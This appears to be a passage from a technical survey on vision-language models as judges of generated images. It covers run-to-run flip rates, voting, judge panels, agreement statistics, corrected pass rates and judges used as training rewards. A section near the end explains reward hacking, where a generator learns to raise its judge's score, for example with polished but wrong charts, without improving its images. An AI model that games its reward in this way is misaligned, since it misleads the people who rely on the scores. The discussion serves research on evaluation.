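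Three experts graded 800 outputs from each of several generators to check the judge. Yang and colleagues then ran the judge five times, at a temperature of 0.1, on the outputs of two of these generators. Its agreement with the experts' majority verdict averaged 0.924 for GPT-Image-2 (standard deviation 0.007 between runs) and 0.936 for Nano Banana 2 (standard deviation 0.008). Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) did about as well in a single run, with agreement of 0.914 and 0.928.

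Those averages are very steady, but they don't tell us how often single verdicts changed. If the judge corrects one mistake and makes a new one elsewhere, its agreement stays the same although two verdicts have flipped. Yang and colleagues don't report a flip rate, but we can estimate one. With N images, independent flips and a flip rate F, the standard deviation σ of the agreement between runs is

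σ = √(F / 2N), so F = 2Nσ²

For GPT-Image-2, this gives 2 × 800 × 0.007² ≈ 0.08, so two runs would disagree on about 63 of the 800 images. The number of images on which each run agrees with the experts would typically differ by only about eight, because most of the flips cancel out. The same calculation gives about 10% for Nano Banana 2. These estimates are rough because a standard deviation from five runs is very uncertain, and the true rates could easily be half or twice as high. Comparing the five sets of verdicts would give the flip rate directly, without any new runs.

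Few papers seem to report how often judges of generated images change their answers between runs. The closest figures come from a medical task, in which VLMs screened for autism by giving yes-or-no labels to 43 home-video clips. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) gave different labels to between 16.3% and 37.2% of the clips, depending on the set-up. If each set-up had three runs, two of them would disagree on about 11% to 25% of the clips on average. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) varied by 7 points over five identical requests. With 43 clips, that is a difference of three clips, so accuracy on a small benchmark can look unstable even when few verdicts change.

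Text judges flip their verdicts mostly on a few hard items. Ayyagari had four judges choose between text answers ten times each, at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) had a flip rate of 4.9% overall but about 40% on the items where it ever changed its verdict, which were only about one in eight. Its ranking of ten models had the same top places in every run. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) flipped 5% to 10% of its verdicts, and its top three or top five often changed from run to run.

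How much these flips matter depends on how the verdicts are used. Suppose a generator passes 62% of 800 images and the judge's flip rate is 8%. The standard error of the pass rate is about 1.7 points, mostly because a different 800 images would give a different pass rate. Averaging over unlimited runs on the same images would only reduce it to 1.6 points. So when comparing generators, adding images usually helps more than adding runs. But someone who uses the judge to pick diagrams for a textbook needs each verdict to be reliable, even if the overall pass rate is stable.

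### Repeatable and wrong

Repeatability is necessary for trusting a single verdict, but it does not show that the verdict is right. A judge that always answers no has a flip rate of zero. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came close to always answering no in SketchJudge, where it accepted one of 1,015 student drawings.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. The judges compared text answers at temperature zero, with hidden reasoning off or minimal, so the figures may not carry over to images. The table shows results for five judges on 350 questions with objectively right answers. Repeatability is 1 if the verdicts never change between runs and 0 if they are no more consistent than chance. Kappa is 1 if the verdicts always match the right answers and 0 if they match no more often than chance.

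| Judge | Repeatability | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 0.98 | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.98 | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.97 | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 0.90 | 12.1% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 0.87 | 19.6% | 0.37 |

Qwen3-8B was as repeatable as Gemini 3.1 Pro and more repeatable than Kimi K2.5, but much less accurate than either. On another benchmark, it showed strong position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) also combined high repeatability with strong position bias, but none of the other 14 judges tested for both did. High repeatability therefore doesn't rule out bias, though the two don't usually occur together. A judge of single images could similarly reject every left-to-right flowchart on every run.

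Repeatability also seems to depend on more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) was by far the most repeatable of Ayyagari's four judges, with 0.13% of its verdicts flipping on one benchmark, but it was slightly less repeatable than average in Norman and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different prompts, questions and output formats, any of which could explain the difference. A model's published flip rate is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the rate with one's own prompt and images.

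### Voting over several runs

The usual remedy for an unsteady judge is to run it an odd number of times and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs end in a majority for yes is

P(majority yes) = Σₖ C(n, k) · sᵏ · (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for all k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs say yes. For five runs and s = 0.8, the chances are 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 for five yeses, 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.410 for four, and 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.205 for three, or about 0.94 in total.

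| Chance of a yes in one run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |

Voting makes the judge's more common verdict on each image even more common. When s = 0.8, this removes most of the mistakes if the image is correct. If the image is wrong, the vote accepts it 94% of the time instead of 80%, which makes the error harder to notice.

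Whether voting lowers the false positive rate depends on how the mistakes are spread across images. Suppose two judges each grade 100 wrong images and accept 20 of them in a typical run. The first accepts every image with probability 0.2, and a majority vote over five runs cuts its false positives to about 6. The second always rejects 75 of the images but accepts each of the other 25 with probability 0.8, and the same vote raises its false positives to about 24. The flip rate, which is 32% for the first judge and 8% for the second, helps to tell these cases apart because a low rate means voting has little noise to remove.

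Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs on average for a majority to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. That is a lot of computation to find the judge's usual answer, which may still be wrong. But sometimes the usual answer is what matters. In *VLTEST*, for example, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) look for mistakes in commercial VLMs and count one only if it recurs in at least three of five new calls.

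An evaluator can also keep the share of yes answers instead of taking a majority vote. *Shape of Thought* (2026) does this with a VLM judge that answers each question five times. An image that gets four yeses out of five would receive the same majority verdict as one that gets five, but it is a better candidate for a person to check.

### Voting over different judges

Using several different models instead of repeated runs of one could correct a mistake that one model always makes, provided the others don't make it too. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses a panel of several VLMs that compare a clear-day photo with a version altered to show other conditions, reason step by step, and answer true or false.

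The value of a panel depends on how often its members are wrong about the same items. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, then their average error rate varies as much as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from 2024 and 2025, made by seven companies. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take that above about 2.6.

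The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B (2025), was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

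Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly raised the correlation between their errors, to 0.456. Choosing judges from different companies did little to lower it. The two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they have more of those mistakes in common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels on 400 pairs of text answers.

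| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five small open models (2024) | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (2026) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| all of these and three Gemini models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The largest panel is equivalent to the largest number of independent judges, but its majority vote is less accurate than that of the three strong models alone. Independence is useful only if the judges are also accurate, since weak judges make different mistakes partly because they make so many.

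These studies are about text, and the correlation could be higher or lower for images. Judges on a panel are likely to share errors, partly because they usually get the same prompt and reference. If the reference is wrong, careful judges will tend to agree on the wrong verdict.

### What to record

A pass rate is hard to reproduce or compare unless the evaluator also records

- the exact version of the judge and the dates of the runs,
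- the full prompt, the order of the images, and their size and file format,
- the temperature, the reasoning effort and the cap on the reply's length,
- the number of runs and how the evaluator combined them, and
- the pass rate's spread between runs, and the flip rate.

A general name such as "Gemini Pro" doesn't identify the exact version used, because it can refer to different versions over time. Some services return the version with each reply, so the evaluator can easily save it. With an open model, the evaluator can also keep a copy of the model.

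Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and Norman and colleagues at least three. Each run has to produce a new reply. Some software saves replies and returns the saved copy when a request is repeated, which would make any judge look perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues switched this feature off for their tests.

A judge can change on the server even under a dated version name, so it's worth regrading a fixed set of images from time to time. With 200 images and a flip rate of 8%, about 16 verdicts should differ from the previous run by chance, roughly half in each direction. If 40 differ, or if all 16 change from no to yes, the judge has probably changed, and scores from before and after shouldn't go in the same table.

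## Checking a judge against people and correcting its scores

Regrading a fixed set of images can show that a judge has changed, but not whether its original grades were correct. People have to grade some of the same images to check that. An evaluator can compare their labels with the judge's to calculate its error rates, then use those rates to estimate what share of a generator's images is correct.

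### Collecting the labels

The labelled images, called the calibration set, should be a random sample from every generator in the comparison, because a judge can make different mistakes on images from different generators. Several people label each image as a whole as correct or wrong, without seeing the judge's verdict or the generator's name. A rule chosen in advance, such as a majority vote, settles disagreements. The judge grades the same images with the prompt and settings of the main evaluation, and the evaluator calculates FNR and FPR separately for each generator.

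A random sample from a weak generator contains few correct images. If only 10 of 100 are correct and the judge rejects two of them, the measured FNR is 20%, but the margin of error is about 25 points either way. Adding the reference images as extra correct examples would be easy, but it would make the FNR look too low, since a judge is very unlikely to reject a reference when comparing it with itself.

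### Measures of agreement

Papers often report a single figure for how often the judge agrees with people, such as the 0.92 to 0.94 in INFOEDIT. Like accuracy, this figure can be high for a useless judge. If people mark 10 of 100 images as correct, a judge that always answers no agrees with them on the other 90, or 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If a is the observed agreement, p the share of images that people accept and q the share that the judge accepts, then

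c = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

For the judge that always says no, c = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters, and alpha also works when some labels are missing.

Kappa still depends on how many of the images are correct. A judge with GPT-5's error rates from SketchJudge (FNR 19.8%, FPR 23.1%) would have a kappa of 0.57 if half the images were correct and 0.31 if a tenth were. Someone comparing those two figures could wrongly conclude that they came from different judges, one much worse than the other.

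The factor 1 − FNR − FPR, known as Youden's J, doesn't have this problem. It is 0.57 in both cases, and zero for a judge that always answers no. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J and the two error rates with every corrected score. Kappa is fine for comparing several judges on the same images, but J is the better guide to how a judge will do on a generator with a different success rate.

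### GenExam's comparison with experts

GenExam's judge gives scores as well as verdicts, so Wang and colleagues measured correlation with expert ratings. The five experts rated each of the 250 GPT-Image-1 images from 1 to 10, then filled in the same checklist and general marks as the judge. The table shows the correlation between several automatic scores and the experts' average rating.

| Automatic score | Pearson correlation |
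|---|---|
| relaxed score from GPT-5 (2025) | 0.844 |
| relaxed score from Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 0.826 |
| GPT-5's checklist score alone | 0.806 |
| VQAScore | 0.179 |
| CLIPScore | 0.165 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. That share is 71% for the GPT-5 judge and 3% for CLIPScore, so CLIPScore is close to useless for exam diagrams. Wang and colleagues chose the weights in the relaxed score to match human preferences, which may slightly inflate the correlations in the top two rows, but the checklist alone also did far better than the older measures.

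The mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', can reveal a judge that scores every image too high, which a correlation can't. Wang and colleagues calculated it for GPT-Image-1 and, using 500 more images, for five other generators. Checklist scores run from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Strict score | Mean error of the checklist score | Correlation with experts |
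|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2% | 0.068 | 0.889 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5% | 0.082 | 0.868 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1% | 0.10 | 0.844 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 12.3% | 0.108 | 0.825 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2.4% | 0.126 | 0.799 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1.5% | 0.134 | 0.782 |

The judge's error is twice as large for the weakest of these generators as for the strongest, so one correction may not fit all of them. The mean absolute error also doesn't show whether the judge's scores were too high or too low. If GPT-5 scored Qwen-Image-2512 too high, the real gap between the generators is larger than the published one, and if too low, smaller. Correcting the strict score of 70.2% requires the FNR and FPR of the strict verdict, which these averages don't provide.

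### How good the people are

People make mistakes too. In SketchJudge, three non-experts graded 160 of the drawings, half of which were correct, using the same instructions as the models. They were right 83.33% of the time on average, while GPT-5 was right 78.42% of the time on the full set. The gap was widest in physics (81.7% for people against 73.4% for GPT-5) and narrowest in charts (85.0% against 82.6%).

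GPT-5 is thus only slightly worse than an untrained person, and with 160 drawings the five-point difference could partly be chance. Su and colleagues present the human figure as a practical baseline, not an upper limit, since experts would probably do better. A judge that reached 83% would match three non-experts but still get one drawing in six wrong.

Having several people label each image reduces errors. If each of three people is wrong on a sixth of the images, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 7%. The real gain is smaller because people share some mistakes, as panels of judges do.

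When few images are correct, even a few labelling mistakes can distort a judge's measured error rate. Suppose 10 of 100 images are correct and the labels are wrong 5% of the time. On average, 9.5 correct images and 4.5 wrong ones will be labelled correct. A perfect judge would reject those 4.5, so its FNR would appear to be 4.5/14, or 32%. It's therefore worth having someone recheck images in the rarer group when the judge and the labels disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements would favour the judge, so a sample of the agreements needs rechecking too.

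### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Since people disagree with each other, a judge can't be expected to agree with all of them. A fairer standard is whether it fits in with a group of annotators about as well as the group's own members do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test, the alt-test. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows:

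1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana. For each image, count how many of the others agree with Ana and how many agree with the judge.
2. Take the share of images on which Ana has more agreement than the judge, and subtract the share on which the judge has more.
3. Use a t-test to check whether this difference is below a margin ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd-workers. The margin allows for the fact that a judge costs less than a person.
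4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that out of 100 images, Ana does better on 12, the judge does better on 8, and they tie on the rest. Ana's advantage is 0.04. The judge easily succeeds against her with ε = 0.2 (t = −3.6), but 100 images are too few to be sure with ε = 0.1 (t = −1.3).

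Because the margin for experts is large, the judge that always says no can pass the test when few images are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 images are correct and three experts label all 100 perfectly. Each expert does better than the judge on the 10 correct images and ties with it on the other 90, so the difference is 0.1. That is significantly below the margin of 0.2 (t = −3.3), so the judge passes against all three. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, and anyone testing a judge on a weak generator needs it because few of the images will be correct.

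*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha. It repeatedly draws three human labels per image, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the agreement before and after. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%, with allowance for chance. Perfect experts never disagree, so the margin is zero and the judge that always says no fails. The test also doesn't require the same people to label every image, which makes it practical for large projects.

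Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard step-by-step prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed, and about 100 items were often enough to pass. One image dataset, in which people name the object in a small photo, also has known right answers. On this dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

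Passing the test means little if the annotators barely agree with each other. Human agreement on preferences between generated images was only 0.12 in two of the datasets. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because random answers sometimes passed in their simulations when it was below 0.1. Agreement should be higher for exam diagrams, which have right and wrong answers, but it still has to be measured.

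The result also depends on who the annotators are. *It's Not What the Image Shows* used the alt-test on thirteen VLMs that labelled idioms. No model passed with any prompt when compared with three people who knew the study well. When the comparison was with three people who had received only the guidelines, two models passed at the recommended margin and seven at a margin of 0.2. Those seven still changed 15.9% of their labels when the researchers added a fitting image that the prompt told them to ignore. A pass therefore applies only to the judge, prompt and group of annotators that were tested.

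A judge's performance can also vary within a task. Calderon and colleagues tested models from 2024 that passed when rating the colours of skin lesions in photos but had trouble with shape, such as whether a border was irregular. The models are old, but this is a bad sign for diagrams, where shape and position usually matter more than colour.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that passes one of these tests can still produce a pass rate that is far too high. At GPT-5's SketchJudge rates, a generator with 20% correct images gets a pass rate of 34.5%. Solving the pass-rate formula for p undoes the error:

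q = p·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·FPR

q − FPR = p·(1 − FNR − FPR)

p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the example, p = (0.345 − 0.231) / 0.571 ≈ 0.20. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges and gives an interval to go with it.

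The error rates have to come from the same kind of task as the scores being corrected. For example, several generators have a strict score of 0% on GenExam, and with the SketchJudge error rates, the formula would estimate that −40% of their images are correct. An estimate slightly below zero can arise by chance, and an evaluator can report it as zero. But −40% is a clear sign that the error rates don't fit. In this case, they don't fit because a strict checklist accepts far fewer wrong images than a single verdict does.

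### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score combines three measured quantities, and each has its own error. Differentiating the formula shows how much each error matters. With J = 1 − FNR − FPR, an error of one point in

- q changes the estimate by 1/J points,
- FPR changes it by (1 − p)/J points, and
- FNR changes it by p/J points.

If n is the number of test images, m₀ the number of wrong calibration images and m₁ the number of correct ones, the standard error is approximately

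SE = (1/J) · √[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p²·FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁ ]

For 1,000 test images and 100 calibration images of each kind, the three terms under the root are:

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| pass rate q | 0.00023 | 16% |
| FPR | 0.00114 | 80% |
| FNR | 0.00006 | 4% |

They add up to about 0.00143, so SE = √0.00143 / 0.571 ≈ 0.066. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives 20% plus or minus 13 points. The interval around the uncorrected 34.5% would extend only 3 points each way but exclude the right answer. With small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate and make two further small adjustments. Their interval here runs from about 5% to 32%.

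Most of the uncertainty comes from FPR because 80% of this generator's images are wrong. Grading 10,000 test images instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin only from 13 points to 12. It helps more to shift the labelling towards wrong images. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for accurate judges, that the ratio of wrong to correct calibration images should be about

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) · √(FPR/FNR)

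This gives roughly two wrong images for every correct one. With 134 wrong and 66 correct images, the margin falls to just under 12 points without adding images. GPT-5 isn't very accurate at these rates, so the best ratio is closer to four to one. A random sample from this generator would have that ratio anyway.

But with a random sample of 200 labelled images, the evaluator could ignore the judge and use the labels alone. If people accept 40 of the 200, the estimate is again 20%, with a margin of 5.5 points. The corrected score, which uses the same 200 labels and 1,000 more verdicts from the judge, is less precise, with a margin of 11.4 points.

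Lee and colleagues calculated that if FNR and FPR are equal, the corrected score can beat the labels alone only if both are below about 15%, even with unlimited test images. When both are 10%, it does better if between 17% and 83% of the images are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) came close. On an easier set of text comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini (2025) was accurate enough.

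### Prediction-powered inference

It seems wasteful to use people's labels only to measure error rates, since they also contain direct evidence about the generator. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses this evidence. It starts from the judge's pass rate on the test images and adds the average difference between people and judge on the labelled ones:

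p = q(test) + [share people accept − share judge accepts](labelled)

If the judge passes 34.5% of both the test images and the labelled images, and people accept 20% of the labelled images, the estimate is 34.5 + (20 − 34.5) = 20%. The formula doesn't divide by J, so a poor judge can't inflate the error in the same way, but the estimate can still be less precise than one from the labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ that depends on how good the judge is:

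p = share people accept + λ · [q(test) − q(labelled)]

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all of these methods. The table applies them to the running example, with 200 randomly chosen labelled images and 1,000 others that only the judge has graded. The last column is for an invented judge whose FNR and FPR are both 5%.

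| Method | Margin with GPT-5's rates | Margin with 5% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| people's labels only | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| correction with FNR and FPR | ±11.4 points | ±4.4 points |
| PPI | ±6.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±5.0 points | ±3.5 points |

For GPT-5 the best λ is about 0.34, so PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels. The 1,000 verdicts narrow the margin as much as labelling about 48 more images would, and even unlimited verdicts would be equivalent to only about 60. For the better judge, the 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to more than 300 labels. Counting the labels a judge saves is a useful way to decide whether to run it.

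Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the correction that uses FNR and FPR when the labelled images are a random sample of the same outputs. They also show that, with enough data and no other information about the images, no method for yes-or-no verdicts is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. So when an evaluator can label a random sample from each generator, PPI++ is the obvious choice.

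### Using one calibration set for several generators

With PPI, labels from one generator can't be used to correct the scores of another that differs in quality. Suppose the labelled images come from a generator that is right half the time. GPT-5 would pass 51.7% of them, which is 1.7 points too many. GPT-5 passes 34.5% of a weaker generator's images, and subtracting 1.7 points gives about 33%, but the true figure is 20%. Each generator therefore needs its own labels, and labelling 200 images from each of 17 generators takes 3,400 labels from every annotator.

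The correction with FNR and FPR still gives 20%, because those rates don't depend on how many images are correct. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both generators, which wasn't true in Bhatnagar's comparison of an image generator with its further-trained version.

When the assumption fails, the correction makes the comparison between generators worse. In the earlier example of two equally accurate generators, the pass rates were 44% and 28% because the judge's FPR was 35% for one and 15% for the other. Correcting both with the shared FNR of 20% and the average FPR of 25% gives 35% and 5%, although the true rate is 20% for both. Dividing by J enlarges every error, including the false gap between the generators, which grows from 16 points to 29.

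In a real example with text, Fiedler found that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with error rates shared by both models widened the estimated gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

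Fiedler suggests calculating J for each model and checking the difference before using the same calibration set for them. This check catches the biology case but not the one with maths questions, where the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Close comparisons therefore need separate labels for each generator. If J is low or differs between generators, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

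## When the verdict is used to train the generator

A generator's images change as it trains, so the judge's error rates can change from one training step to the next. Correcting the pass rate afterwards doesn't undo what the generator has already learned from wrong verdicts.

The generator makes several images for a prompt, the judge gives each one a score, called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. Flow-GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares the images made for the same prompt. If four images have yes-probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm makes the first image more likely and the other three less likely. Plain yes-or-no verdicts also work, but if all four images get a no, the algorithm has no difference to learn from.

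Training needs many more verdicts than a benchmark does, which is a reason to keep each one short. During training, Ban and colleagues limit the judge to one word per question.

### Why leniency matters more

In a benchmark, accepting a wrong image makes the pass rate slightly too high. In training, it makes the generator produce more images like that one. The important quantity is therefore the share of accepted images that are correct, known as precision. With p as the share of all images that are correct,

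precision = p·(1 − FNR) / [p·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·FPR]

Suppose 5% of a generator's images are correct and the judge has an FNR of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.23, close to GPT-5's (2025) rates on student drawings. Out of 1,000 images, the judge accepts 40 of the 50 correct ones and about 219 of the 950 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted images are correct.

Halving the FNR would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 27%. A judge that rejected half of the correct images but accepted only 5% of the wrong ones would do better still, at 34%. Easier prompts also raise precision. With the original error rates, it is 47% when a fifth of the images are correct and 78% when half are. It may therefore be better to start training on prompts the generator already sometimes gets right.

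The problem looks worse when measured per prompt. If the generator makes 12 images per prompt and each has an independent 5% chance of being correct, 54% of prompts get no correct image. The judge will still nearly always accept at least one of the 12, so for about half of the prompts, training would reward only incorrect images.

### How training can favour the mistakes

Many training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Bhatnagar restates a known result about where such training ends up if it works perfectly. If p₀(x) is the original chance of image x, r(x) its reward and β the weight of the penalty, then

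new chance of x ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

With a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, every accepted image becomes more likely by the same factor, exp(1/β), relative to the rejected ones. Applied to the example above, this gives:

| Factor | Judge's pass rate | Images that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 26% | 5% |
| 6 | 68% | 11% |
| 100 | 97% | 15% |

The generator improves, but by much less than the judge's verdicts suggest. More training can't raise accuracy above about 15%, because the proportion of accepted images that are correct stays the same. In real training of one generator, Bhatnagar found that the odds of a correct image rose about sixfold on average, but the factor varied widely between prompts.

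If the judge scores some wrong images higher than correct ones, training can lower the generator's accuracy even as the average reward rises. Suppose a polished chart with a wrong axis gets a yes-probability of 0.98, and a correct but cramped chart gets 0.80. If the two were equally common at first and β is 0.05, the formula makes the wrong chart about 37 times as common as the correct one.

This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the image. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it more strictly, as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. The training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, so reward hacking doesn't require any intent to cheat.

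### Comparing with the generator's own best images

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, built their judge around a comparison. Their system, *RewardDance*, works as follows:

1. The generator makes up to 16 images for a prompt. The judge compares them in pairs, and the best become reference images.
2. The generator makes a new image.
3. The judge receives the prompt, a reference, the new image and a list of criteria, such as whether the objects and any text match the prompt.
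4. It answers whether the new image is better than the reference. The reward is the probability of "yes".
5. The training algorithm adjusts the generator to raise that probability, leaving the judge unchanged.

The reference here is the generator's best attempt, which may be incorrect. If it shows a molecule with nine carbon atoms instead of eight, a new image with the same mistake could be judged better just because its lettering is neater.

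Wu and colleagues trained judges of five sizes, from 1 to 26 billion parameters, and used each to train two generators. People then checked whether the generators' images showed the main elements of 240 prompts. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with human preferences on pairs from datasets it hadn't trained on.

| Judge (2025) | Agreement on unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev score | Seedream 3.0 score |
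|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges mostly led to better generators, especially for Seedream. A judge's size predicted the generator's improvement better than its agreement on familiar data did. The 4-billion-parameter judge had lower agreement on that data than the 2-billion-parameter one (65.4% against 69.4%), yet Seedream improved much more with the larger judge.

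Adding the reference image raised scores slightly. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, FLUX's score rose from 71.6 to 73.0 and Seedream's from 81.0 to 81.6. The quality of the reference mattered more. Seedream scored 83.6 with the best two of 16 images as references and 80.6 with the worst two.

Training the judge on reasoning written by a larger VLM raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. Some of that reasoning came before the verdict and some after. When training the generator, Wu and colleagues have the judge give its verdict first to save computation. The reward therefore doesn't depend on any reasoning the judge writes then, so the gain must come from what the judge learned during its own training.

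Wu and colleagues also say that their larger judges resist reward hacking, because late in training the rewards from the 26-billion-parameter judge still varied widely, while those from the smallest judges had nearly stopped varying. They take low variation as a sign that the generator has settled on a narrow set of images that score well. But varied rewards don't show that the high-scoring images are better, and a generator that got everything right would also have little variation. The human scores are stronger evidence, but they only measure whether the requested elements are present, so a picture with all the right objects and a deformed hand could still score well.

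### Learning from critiques without writing them

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) studied that effect of reasoning more directly in *Joint Reward Modeling* (JRM). Their judge, based on Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), scores image edits. During its training it has two tasks, to rank edits as people did and to write a critique of each edit. GPT-5 wrote 200,000 critiques for it to learn from. The training loss combines the two:

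loss = 0.3 · ranking loss + 0.7 · writing loss

Once trained, the judge outputs only a score, so it takes no more compute to run than a judge that was never trained to write critiques. Yang and colleagues compared several versions of the judge on two benchmarks of human preferences.

| What the judge learned to write | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% |
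| critiques of other images | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| critiques, written without knowing the human score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| critiques, written to fit the human score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Shuffling the critiques made the judge much worse (third row), so not just any extra text helps. GPT-5 was normally given the human score before it wrote a critique, which could produce justifications of the score rather than analysis, but hiding the score lowered the result by only about a point (fourth row).

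Training with the better judge also produced a better generator. On GEdit-Bench, the editing model OmniGen2 gained 1.00 points when trained with JRM and 0.82 with the version that had learned only to rank. On a second benchmark, the gains were 0.50 and 0.23. But models grade both benchmarks, so part of these gains could come from mistakes that JRM and the graders share.

### Training through the judge

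A score indicates how good an image is but not how to improve it. With an open VLM, an algorithm can also calculate how each pixel affects the probability of "yes", and pass that information back to the generator. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) does this with a question about each image and the loss

loss = −log P(desired answer | image, question)

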